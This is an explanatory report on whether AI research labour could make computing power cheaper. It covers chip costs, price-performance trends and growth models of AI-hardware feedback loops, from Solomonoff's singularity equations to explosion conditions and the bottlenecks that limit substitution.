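# Can AI labour make computing power cheaper? Chip design, manufacturing and the hardware cost curve

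## What computing power costs and where research labour enters that cost

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips that work together, often by the hundred thousand, in data centres. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in operations or hours of chip time. It is the largest expense in developing AI. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

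A dollar buys far more compute than it did ten years ago because engineers have kept improving chips. AI systems now do some of that engineering. If AI labour (thinking work that AI systems do instead of people) makes chips better or cheaper, the same money buys more compute. The extra compute can then run more AI labour, some of which can go into improving chips again. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, traces the general idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines.

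It is an open question how strong this loop would be with real chips. Optimists expect it to make hardware costs fall much faster than they have so far. Sceptics point out that making chips cheaper also takes factories, experiments, capital and waiting time, and that adding research labour doesn't reduce these proportionally. The answer depends largely on how chips are designed and made, and on what their users pay for.

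### From process research to a rented hour

Well before anyone designs a chip such as Nvidia's GB300, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, has to develop a manufacturing process, the recipe for building transistors of a given size. TSMC buys its most complex machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography tools that print features smaller than a virus. Inventing the process and the machines is thinking work, though researchers have to test their ideas on physical wafers, but building a 165-ton lithography tool is physical production.

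Nvidia's engineers then settle the architecture, which covers what the chip should do, which blocks of logic it contains and how they connect. They write the logic as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuits do but not where they go. They use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn that code into a physical layout that follows TSMC's rules for its process. Along the way they simulate the design, scan the code for errors and prove parts of the logic correct. All of this is mental work done on computers. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees. The work ends at tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory.

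Specialists then make photomasks, the stencils that carry the chip's patterns, and TSMC's factory, or fab, uses them to build up circuits on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. This takes hundreds of steps of depositing, exposing, etching and polishing, and machines already do almost all of the work. People maintain the tools, watch for defects and look for ways to raise yield, the share of chips without defects. Some of the labour in the fab is therefore research, and IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists talent and know-how among the things a fab needs to run.

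Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their own fabs and ship it to TSMC, which mounts it beside the processor in a single package. The package is then tested, including for a period at extreme temperatures and voltages. These are also physical steps, although inventing a new way to stack or join chips is research. Manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble the packaged chips into servers and racks.

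The last stage before use is building the data centre, and electricians and builders do most of that work. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts construction of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at around two years with a few thousand workers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a similar build time, 2.1 years, for gigawatt-scale sites generally. Once the site is running, it needs few staff, and its owner uses the chips or rents them out by the hour.

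Forethought distinguishes thinking from physical work. It calls the research and design done at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and their peers "chip technology", and the building and running of factories "chip production". AI could in principle take over all of chip technology without robots. The cost of designing a chip is incurred once and spread over every copy, and IAPS estimates that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024 alone. The cost of physical work recurs with every wafer, rack and building.

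### What an owner pays for

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion to build, with roughly two-thirds spent on IT equipment and one-third on real estate and power infrastructure. Other estimates give a similar split. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. Foxconn's chairman put the cost at up to $47 billion with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, with about $32 billion of that for the racks (Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*).

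Up-front spending understates the chips' share of the total cost, because servers need replacing much sooner than buildings do. In a separate model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI converts up-front spending into a yearly charge that covers both replacement and the return investors require. The charge is 24% of the up-front cost for servers and networking and 13% for the facility. Electricity would cost about $0.6 billion a year on Epoch's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, machines drawing 71% of their maximum power on average, and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads.

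IT spending still has to be divided between AI chips and everything else. The brokerage Bernstein estimated in autumn 2025 that graphics processors (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip, make up 39% of the cost of building a data centre, according to the Investing.com article *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Bernstein put mechanical and electrical systems at close to one-third, so GPUs account for a little under three-fifths of the rest. The split below applies that proportion and Epoch's yearly charges to Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 building cost.

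| Item | Cost to build 1 GW | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | $16bn | $3.8bn | 43% |
| Other IT equipment | $11bn | $2.7bn | 31% |
| Buildings, land and power infrastructure | $14bn | $1.8bn | 20% |
| Electricity | none | $0.6bn | 7% |

The total of $8.9 billion a year is close to the $8.5 billion in Epoch's own model, which also counts maintenance, staff and taxes. The shares are approximate because they combine three sources that may define a gigawatt differently. Electricity's share is the least certain. Bernstein, which assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Foxconn both put electricity at $1.3 billion a year, which would roughly double its share. The assumed life of the hardware affects the total more. In Epoch's model, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

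Research that improves a chip's performance reduces every part of the cost of an operation, while research that makes the same chip cheaper to buy affects less than half of it. If Nvidia halved the price of a chip and changed nothing else, the yearly cost of the site would fall by about 21%, because chips are only 43% of it. If the chip instead did twice the work at the same price and power draw, every item in the table would support twice as much computation, and the cost of each operation would fall by half.

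### Production cost, sale price and rent

Cheaper manufacturing has an even smaller effect, because a chip sells for several times what it costs to make. Epoch AI estimates that the components of all the AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $53 billion in 2025, with memory the largest part. The chips' first owners paid about $196 billion that year, based on the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's sales data. Production cost was therefore roughly 27% of what buyers spent, though the comparison is inexact because the sales data also include a few Chinese designers. The rest covers the designers' research, software and profit. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's gross profit alone makes up around 29% of the cost of building a data centre.

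Rent also depends on the owner's other costs and on how many hours customers pay for. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost*, from the venture capital firm Wing, converts the price of a rack into an owner's cost per hour. The rack holds 72 chips and costs $5.68 million installed. Writing that off evenly over five years and adding about $318,000 a year in other costs gives $2.88 per chip-hour if customers pay for 80% of the available hours, and $3.84 if they pay for 60%. An even write-off leaves out the return that investors expect. Replacing it with Epoch's 24% yearly charge raises the cost at 80% to about $3.33.

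These are costs to the owner. The rent a customer pays can be higher or lower, depending on the supply of chips and the demand for them. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model*, a commercial tool for data-centre investors, therefore calculates ownership cost from servers, power, space and capital, and separately estimates future rents from supply and demand.

A large cut in the cost of making a chip can make compute only slightly cheaper. In an invented example, a chip costs $8,000 to make and sells for $30,000, and researchers find a way to cut its production cost by a quarter, or $2,000. Buyers gain nothing unless the seller lowers the price. If the seller passes on the full saving, the price falls by 7%. Since chips are 43% of ownership cost, an hour of compute then becomes about 3% cheaper to provide. Whether customers get that 3% saving depends on competition between the firms that rent out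 chips.

### How fast price-performance has improved

Price-performance is the amount of computation per second that one dollar of hardware buys. The newest measurement, from Epoch AI's sales data, divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 is a rise of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which doubles price-performance every 1.7 years. Epoch multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles, so doubling a chip's speed by halving the precision of its arithmetic does not count as an improvement.

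This figure should be treated with caution because most of the growth over the twelve quarters came from one change of chip generation. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The average would also rise without any advance in technology if spending moved from Nvidia's chips towards Google's in-house ones. Epoch counts Nvidia's chips at their sale price but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, since neither sold its chips outright in this period. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, partly because the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin.

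The trend looks slower over a longer period. According to Epoch AI's overview, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is equivalent to growth of 32% a year. Davidson and co-authors (2026), who model the feedback between AI and hardware research, take a rate of 37% a year from Epoch's work, which implies a doubling time of 2.2 years (log 2 / log 1.37). Over ten years, performance per dollar would increase 16-fold at 32% a year, 23-fold at 37% and 54-fold at 49%. The 37% figure seems a sensible baseline, since it lies between the long-run rate and the recent one and just inside the recent rate's confidence interval.

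Better hardware also accounts for less than half of the growth in compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026, while price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year. Increased spending must account for the rest.

### One-off gains and lasting ones

One change of generation is not enough to tell whether the 2025 jump was a level shift or a slope change, because the two look alike at first. A level shift is a single fall in cost after which the old trend resumes, while a slope change makes cost fall faster from then on. The table starts from a cost of 100 per unit of compute and compares the baseline improvement of 37% a year with an immediate 20% cut in cost and with a permanent rise in the rate of improvement to 50% a year.

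| Years from now | Baseline | One-off 20% cut | Faster rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 58.4 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 16.6 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

The one-off cut gives the lower cost for more than two years, but it only ever brings the baseline forward by about eight and a half months. The faster rate overtakes it midway through the third year, and after ten years the cost under the faster rate is half that under the one-off cut.

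A trend can consist of level shifts, or one-off gains, that arrive at regular intervals, and it lasts only as long as new ones keep arriving. Lower numerical precision is an example. Halving the precision of a chip's arithmetic roughly doubles its speed, and over the past decade designers went from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Epoch AI judged that most of the easy gains of this kind were gone by 2025. An AI system that found one clever layout trick would produce a level shift. To speed up the trend, AI labour would have to keep finding new improvements faster than people have.

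### How research turns into better hardware

Economists describe the link between research and technical progress with an ideas production function. For hardware it reads:

dH/dt ∝ L^λ · H^(1−β)

H is hardware quality, which in practice means price-performance, and dH/dt is how fast it improves. L is research effort, the amount of thinking that people and AI systems put into chips, manufacturing processes and equipment at a given time.

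The exponent λ (lambda) represents the penalty for having many researchers working at once. They duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results, so twice as many usually achieve less than twice as much per year. There is no penalty if λ is 1, but if it is 0.5, doubling the research staff speeds up progress by only 41%.

The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by H gives the percentage growth rate of hardware quality, which is proportional to L^λ / H^β. When β is above zero, each improvement makes the next improvement of the same percentage harder, so the research staff must grow to keep the growth rate steady. If β is 0.25, for instance, the growth rate that a fixed research staff can achieve falls by 16% with each doubling of hardware quality.

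How fast the staff must grow depends on the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research, which is the number of times hardware quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. This definition is exact when research effort grows at a steady rate or when λ is 1. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, for example, r is 2 and quality doubles twice. A high r can come from researchers working well in parallel or from a field where good ideas are still plentiful, and these cannot be distinguished using only the past growth of hardware and research effort. Forethought estimates that r has historically been about 5 for all inputs to hardware research, and expects a lower figure for thinking work alone because research budgets also pay for experiments and machines.

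In the past, L grew because companies hired more engineers, and better chips did not increase the supply of engineers. AI labour changes this because it runs on the chips it helps to improve. When H rises, a fixed budget buys more compute, which can run more AI labour. Putting some of that labour into hardware research raises L, which raises H again. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, each doubling would come sooner than the one before whenever r was above 1. Each cycle also takes time. Forethought estimates that it takes months to bring a new technology into existing fabs and many more months to produce a stock of the new chips.

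## The case that AI researchers would make hardware much cheaper

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gave equations for the feedback loop between AI labour and cheaper hardware. It started from Moore's law, here meaning the tendency of computing power per dollar to double at regular intervals. Human engineers and scientists had produced those doublings, and Solomonoff asked what would happen once AI systems did that work while running on the computers they were improving.

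Ord (2026) retells the argument in its simplest form in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed under AI researchers takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The first ten, a thousandfold gain that would take 20 years at the original pace, would be complete about a day and a half before the four years were up. Mathematicians call the point at which a quantity grows beyond every limit in a finite time a singularity.

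Solomonoff's own version also takes account of what AI labour costs. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. He let x stand for the computing power a dollar buys. Two equations link them:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

R is yearly spending on AI, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. The second equation makes the percentage growth of x proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A so that people alone would double x every four years, the pace he assumed in 1985, so a community twice as large would double it in two. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because dc/dt rises with the square of c, the community in the model becomes infinitely large at a finite date.

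The singularity is a little over four and a half years away if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1 and a little over 21 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Spending is constant in this model, so all the acceleration comes from the same budget buying more and more AI labour.

Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. In his main case, an AI budget of $10 million a year begins when machines equal to ten thousand scientists cost $100 million. He expected the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold over the following 11 years. He said this result depends on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially. His β in the ideas production function is zero, so ideas never get harder to find. He admitted that each stretch of the trend had needed a radically new technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated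 circuits, and that confidence in the next ones rested on past performance.

### How much of Moore's law the argument needs

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Moravec examined how far that assumption could be weakened. He first assumed that each piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people produce knowledge at a steady pace, the result is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers also produce knowledge, in proportion to their speed, the curve looks much the same for a long time and then shoots up to a singularity.

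Moravec thought the first assumption was too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete and searching a larger body of knowledge takes more computation. He instead assumed that computing power grows with the square of accumulated knowledge, and was surprised that this still produced a singularity. When he assumed that computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, the result was exponential growth with no singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) gives a more exact boundary. If a quantity grows at a rate proportional to itself raised to some power, any power above 1 produces a singularity, though powers closer to 1 delay it. In his units, the singularity occurs at time 1 for a power of 2 and at time 10 for a power of 1.1.

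Ord presents the result in terms of generations of machines, each of which designs the next in a time inversely proportional to its own speed. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the times shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1.65 times the length of the first generation. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any number, so there is no singularity. The dividing line between the two cases is growth only slightly faster than n, at n·log n·log log n and so on.

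So a slowdown in Moore's law doesn't by itself refute the argument. In the n² case, the tenth generation is only 23% faster than the ninth, and later gains are smaller still, yet the series still ends in a finite time. The argument does need the generation time to shrink towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely in practice.

Growth can also speed up without reaching a singularity. Moravec found a narrow class of equations that produce double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred an equation of this kind because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The distinction has little practical importance for hardware costs, because chip buyers would notice costs halving faster and faster long before anyone could tell which curve the costs were following.

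Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, argues that such models can be used even by people who don't expect anything to become infinite. He treats a singularity in an equation as the region where factors left out of the model take over, and says the model should be judged by how well it fits before then. For example, several researchers found that world population followed a curve heading for a singularity, as more people produced more innovations that could support more people. The curve fit well until about 1970, when population growth fell below it. Optimists about hardware similarly expect progress to accelerate for a period and then reach some limit, which they think may be many doublings away.

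### Three loops instead of one

Solomonoff and Moravec treated progress in computing as a single process. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) split it into three loops in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note from Forethought. In the software loop, AI systems improve training methods, training data and everything else about AI except the compute it runs on. The other two loops follow Forethought's division of the chip industry. AI systems do the thinking work in the chip technology loop, and robots join them to do the physical work in the chip production loop.

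AI would probably take over the loops in that order. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out that software research suits current AI systems because it happens entirely on computers and its results are comparatively easy to measure. Chip technology is also mostly thinking work, but it draws on specialised knowledge held by many companies. AI can't take over chip production until there are capable robots.

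The time lags lengthen in the same order. A software improvement needs experiments and perhaps a new training run before it makes AI labour more productive. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours thinks a software-driven acceleration could unfold over months. A better chip must also be manufactured, which adds many months. Making more chips requires new factories and the robots to build them. According to 80,000 Hours, people who expect the chip and robot loops to drive most of the acceleration typically expect it to take five to 20 years.

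For each loop, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated the returns, r, and then judged how likely the loop was to sustain accelerating progress. The last column gives the probability they assigned if the faster loops are also running.

| Loop | Estimated r | Probability that the loop alone accelerates | Probability together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1 | about 50% | about 50% |
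| Chip technology | about 4, possibly less | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | about 80% | about 90% |

The software figure is about 50% because estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's work on how efficiently programs use computation implies an r of about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. These figures leave out the value of AI systems that can do new things, which would raise r, and the shortage of compute for experiments, which would lower it. Of two Forethought studies that allow for both, one gives a central estimate of 1.2 and the other a range of 0.5 to 2.

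For chip technology, the estimate starts from Forethought's historical r of about 5 for all research inputs. This falls to 3 on the assumption that thinking work makes up 60% of those inputs. But developers can use better chips to train more capable models as well as to run more copies of the same AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think this roughly doubles the effect, raising r to 6. They then reduce it to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and allow for a further reduction because some experts believe that current chip technology is approaching physical limits.

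An r of 4 would be well above 1, the level at which acceleration stops, so a probability of only 65% implies considerable doubt about the estimate. The doubling for more capable models is a judgement about AI training that the history of chips can't confirm. Without it, the same discount for exhausted ideas would give an r of 2, which is much closer to the threshold.

If robots can do all the physical work of chip production, twice as many robots and factories can build twice as many new ones, which gives an r of exactly 1 regardless of past rates of invention. Any improvement in robot technology pushes r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. In a review of growth models, the economists Trammell and Korinek reach the compatible conclusion that fully automating production, so that machines can reproduce themselves, would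 dramatically raise economic growth. They find that automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

The probabilities cover whether progress would accelerate, not how much or how soon. Chip production has the highest probability, but its r is only a little above 1 and each cycle involves years of construction, so it could accelerate for a long time before the price of compute changed much. The percentages also assume that AI has fully automated the relevant work and that no regulation or other human decision slows it down. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe the note as rough and say the overall likelihood is lower once human bottlenecks are included.

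When several loops run together, their r values add up, so two loops that are too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together. But the combined probabilities are lower than they would be if the loops were independent, because the loops share risks. For instance, if extra intelligence does little to help research, all three loops will be weaker. With independent chances of 50% and 65%, at least one of the first two loops would accelerate 83% of the time, compared with 75% in the table.

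### How revenue strengthens the loop

80,000 Hours adds a financial argument to the technological one. Suppose a chip that costs $2 an hour to run can do the job of a knowledge worker. It might then earn $20 an hour, or even $200, and investors would put trillions of dollars a year into making more such chips. Revenue from these chips would pay for the next batch. The chips would also run more AI workers, whom AI companies could assign to improving chips and chip production.

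As evidence that doubling computing power more than doubles revenue, 80,000 Hours notes that the computing power of leading AI companies has grown three- to fourfold a year while their revenue has grown four- to fivefold. This is weak evidence, though, because better algorithms and the spread of a new product would also have raised revenue over the same years.

The revenue loop affects the hardware cost curve less directly than the research loops do. Buying more chips increases the world's compute without making any one chip better value, and a rush of buyers could raise chip prices. Costs fall only to the extent that the money funds research or that manufacturers learn to produce chips more cheaply at larger scale. Revenue still strengthens the case because it increases the supply of AI labour, and so the amount available for hardware research.

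### Deriving the explosion condition

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the technological and economic loops in one model of growth. Its central result is the explosion condition, an inequality that determines when growth speeds up without limit.

The first step is to measure AI labour, written here as M. It depends on the capital invested in chips (K), on how much computation each dollar of that capital buys (H, hardware quality) and on how much useful work AI software gets out of each unit of computation (S, software quality):

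M = S · H · K

H times K is the amount of compute, so AI labour equals compute times software quality. Doubling H, K or software quality doubles AI labour, and small percentage increases in them add together. This measure counts the amount of work and treats a more intelligent AI as equivalent to more copies of the old one. Ord regards models built on it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

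AI labour then enters hardware research. Let fH be the research automation share in hardware, the fraction of its research tasks that AI can do, and let N be the number of people doing the rest. Total research input is:

L = M^fH · N^(1−fH)

If the number of people stays the same, 1% more AI labour adds fH percent to research input. If AI can do 20% of the tasks (fH = 0.2), for example, 10% more AI labour adds about 2%.

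The third step links research to better hardware. The growth rate of H is proportional to L^λ / H^β, so it stays constant only if H grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is rH, the returns to research in hardware. In the long run, therefore, 1% more AI labour raises hardware quality by fH·rH percent. By the same reasoning, it raises software quality by fS·rS percent and A, the technology used in the rest of the economy, by fA·rA percent.

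The remaining step covers investment. Output of goods and services, Y, depends on technology, capital and labour:

Y = A · K^α · (M^fY · N^(1−fY))^(1−α)

Here fY is the share of production tasks that AI can do, α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and 1 − α is labour's share. If businesses invest a constant fraction of output, K eventually grows at the same percentage rate as Y, whether the capital is chips or anything else. A 1% rise in AI labour then directly raises output by (1−α)·fY percent through production tasks and by fA·rA percent through better technology. The extra output pays for extra capital, which raises output again, and this repeated reinvestment divides both effects by 1 − α. In total, output and K each rise by fY + fA·rA/(1−α) percent.

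AI labour is the product of S, H and K, so the three effects add up. Growth becomes explosive if 1% more AI labour leads, after all these effects have worked through, to more than 1% of further AI labour:

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

If the sum is below 1, each round of feedback is smaller than the last and the effect dies away, whereas if it is above 1, each round is larger.

### How little automation the model requires

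Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use an rS of about 1, an rH of 5, an rA of 0.32 and a labour share of 0.6, so the last term of the condition is 0.53 times fA. For each group of sectors, the table gives the sum under full automation and the share that AI would have to automate to reach the threshold.

| Sectors that AI automates to an equal degree | Sum at full automation | Share needed to reach the threshold |
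|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.0 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 5.0 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6.0 | 17% |
| All research and production | 7.5 | 13% |

The threshold for hardware is only 20%, with people still doing four-fifths of the research tasks, because each doubling of research input brings five doublings of hardware quality (an rH of 5). If AI labour grows a thousandfold and AI does 20% of the tasks, research input rises by a factor of 1,000^0.2, or about four. Those two doublings of research bring ten doublings of hardware quality, which make hardware about a thousand times better. The same budget then runs a thousand times as much AI labour as before, matching the original increase. At 21%, the resulting increase would be slightly larger than the original one, and growth would gradually speed up.

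Automation below the threshold would also make hardware costs fall faster. The estimates here cover the hardware loop alone, hold software and chip budgets constant, and assume that growth in the number of human researchers accounts for the baseline improvement in price-performance of 37% a year. If AI did 10% of the research tasks, the long-run rate in the model would rise to 76% a year, and price-performance would double every 15 months instead of every 26. The rate would rise slowly, however. Even with no penalty for researchers working in parallel, it would reach only about 48% a year after ten years, unless the arrival of AI also gave research a large one-off boost.

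The paper's best-known result assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation everywhere else. Software contributes 1 × 1 = 1.00 to the sum. Hardware research contributes 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, production 0.05 and other research 0.05 × 0.53, or about 0.03. The total is 1.33, which is above 1. The inequality doesn't show when a singularity would happen, so Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. It reached a singularity within six years.

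Hardware research accounts for three-quarters of the amount by which that sum exceeds 1, although AI does only 5% of that research. It could also help offset a weak software loop. If rS were 0.5, the bottom of Forethought's range, the sum would fall to 0.83 and growth would not be explosive. The sum would rise back above 1 if AI did 9% of hardware research instead of 5%.

### Why hardware is the strongest lever

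An additional percentage point of automation in hardware research adds 0.05 to the sum, compared with 0.01 in software research or production and about 0.005 in other research. Hardware's advantage comes entirely from the value of rH, since doubling hardware quality has the same effect on AI labour in the equations as doubling software quality.

That value is based on the history of Moore's law. 80,000 Hours cites an 18-fold rise in semiconductor investment between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. It says computing power grew fivefold for each doubling of investment, but by its own figures computing power doubled nearly five times, a gain of about 27-fold. Software has no comparable record, which is one reason 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for the hardware loop stronger than for the software one.

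A lower rH would raise the thresholds in proportion. The 2025 Forethought note put r at about 3 for thinking work alone, before adjusting for more capable models. With that value, AI would have to automate 33% of hardware research instead of 20%. With an rH of 2, it would have to automate half. These shares are still modest for anyone who expects AI to do nearly all of the thinking work in chip design and process research, so on the model's assumptions the optimistic case holds even if rH, its most important number, is much lower.

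Two of those assumptions are simplifications in the baseline model. The model has no bottlenecks, which favours explosive growth. Adding AI labour to the automated tasks always raises research output, even if the people doing the other tasks get no extra help. In the 20% example, each thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research output only fourfold, but this continues without limit. The model also keeps the automated shares fixed, which works against explosive growth, since more capable AI would presumably take over more tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

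## The case that factories, experiments and time limit the gain

In the explosion model, more AI labour always gets more research done, even if the number of people stays the same. Sceptics find this implausible. They would expect a chip company to stop speeding up quite soon if AI could write and check unlimited RTL code but the same few architects still had to decide what the chip should do.

The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how readily firms swap one input for another. If people become 1% more expensive relative to AI labour, firms raise their ratio of AI labour to people by σ percent. The constant-elasticity formula assumes that σ is the same at every ratio. For AI labour M and human labour N, it gives a research input of:

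L = [s·M^ρ + (1−s)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

M and N both start at 1, and s is AI labour's share of the value of all research work at that point. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes M^s · N^(1−s), the version used in the explosion model. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so M^ρ shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows. Soon only the human term matters, so further AI labour adds almost nothing.

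The table shows research input when s is 20% and the number of people stays the same.

| Increase in AI labour | σ = 1 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| 100 times | 2.51 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.98 | 1.81 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 1.95 | 1.25 | 1.10 |

With σ at 0.5, nearly all of the gain from a thousandfold increase in AI labour comes from the first tenfold increase. If the returns to hardware research are 5, a research input of 1.25 eventually makes hardware 1.25^5, or about three times, better than it would have been. This one-time gain equals three and a half years of progress at the baseline rate of 37% a year. With σ at 1, the same thousandfold increase makes hardware about a thousand times better.

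### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied this reasoning to AI, which they treated as the latest form of automation. They argued that the tasks AI can't do may hold back growth, although growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on that work and calls such tasks weak links. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

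The bottom row of the table follows from a formula that Jones and Tonetti derive for the gain from making a group of tasks infinitely productive:

gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

They apply the same model to the whole economy. If AI did half of all paid human work with infinite productivity, it would take over work that accounts for about a third of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 between that work and the rest of the economy, total output would rise by less than 20%.

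Jones and Tonetti base their choice of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. The mean in one survey of these studies is 0.3, and newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti regard these figures as upper limits for substitution between tasks, because firms in the data could also automate more tasks when workers became expensive.

They also point out that computers' share of business income fell from around 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, such a large fall in its price should have raised that share. The figures predate most of the present spending on AI chips, so they may understate what computing power can now replace. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay, argues that better chips speed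 up the computation-heavy software used to design new chips, but that this loop has never produced runaway improvement.

None of this evidence measures σ for chip research. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend on another uncertain number, how quickly firms have automated tasks in the past, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across the private business sector. Halving the assumed pace of automation reduces that minimum to 0.1 points.

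The forecasts still illustrate how weak links can delay an explosion without preventing it. If automation continues as before, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, once the last weak links have gone. Research is automated along with everything else in both cases, so the delay comes from the time needed to automate the remaining tasks.

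### How fast the human tasks would have to disappear

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that bottlenecks leave the explosion threshold intact as long as the share of tasks left to people falls fast enough. The constant-elasticity formula shows how fast that is. Let h be the share of research tasks that only people can do, and suppose that AI labour is already abundant and that people can move to whichever tasks remain. Research input is then proportional to:

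N / h^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5, halving h quadruples research input, because twice as many people work on each remaining task and half as many tasks slow the project.

The next step is to link h to better technology. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the human-only share by μ (mu) percent. The same device works for hardware if better chips allow developers to train more capable models, which then take over more research tasks. Hardware that is 1% better raises research input by μ/(1−σ) percent, and this in turn raises hardware quality by rH times as much. The loop therefore strengthens itself if:

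rH · μ / (1−σ) > 1

If rH is 5 and σ is 0.5, μ has to exceed 0.1, which means each doubling of hardware quality must eliminate about 7% of the tasks that still need people. If rH is only 2 and σ is 0.3, the figure rises to about 22%. Neither figure seems out of reach, given how quickly AI systems have taken on new kinds of work, but past progress does not directly measure μ for chip research. The review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, though it calls the evidence for this indirect.

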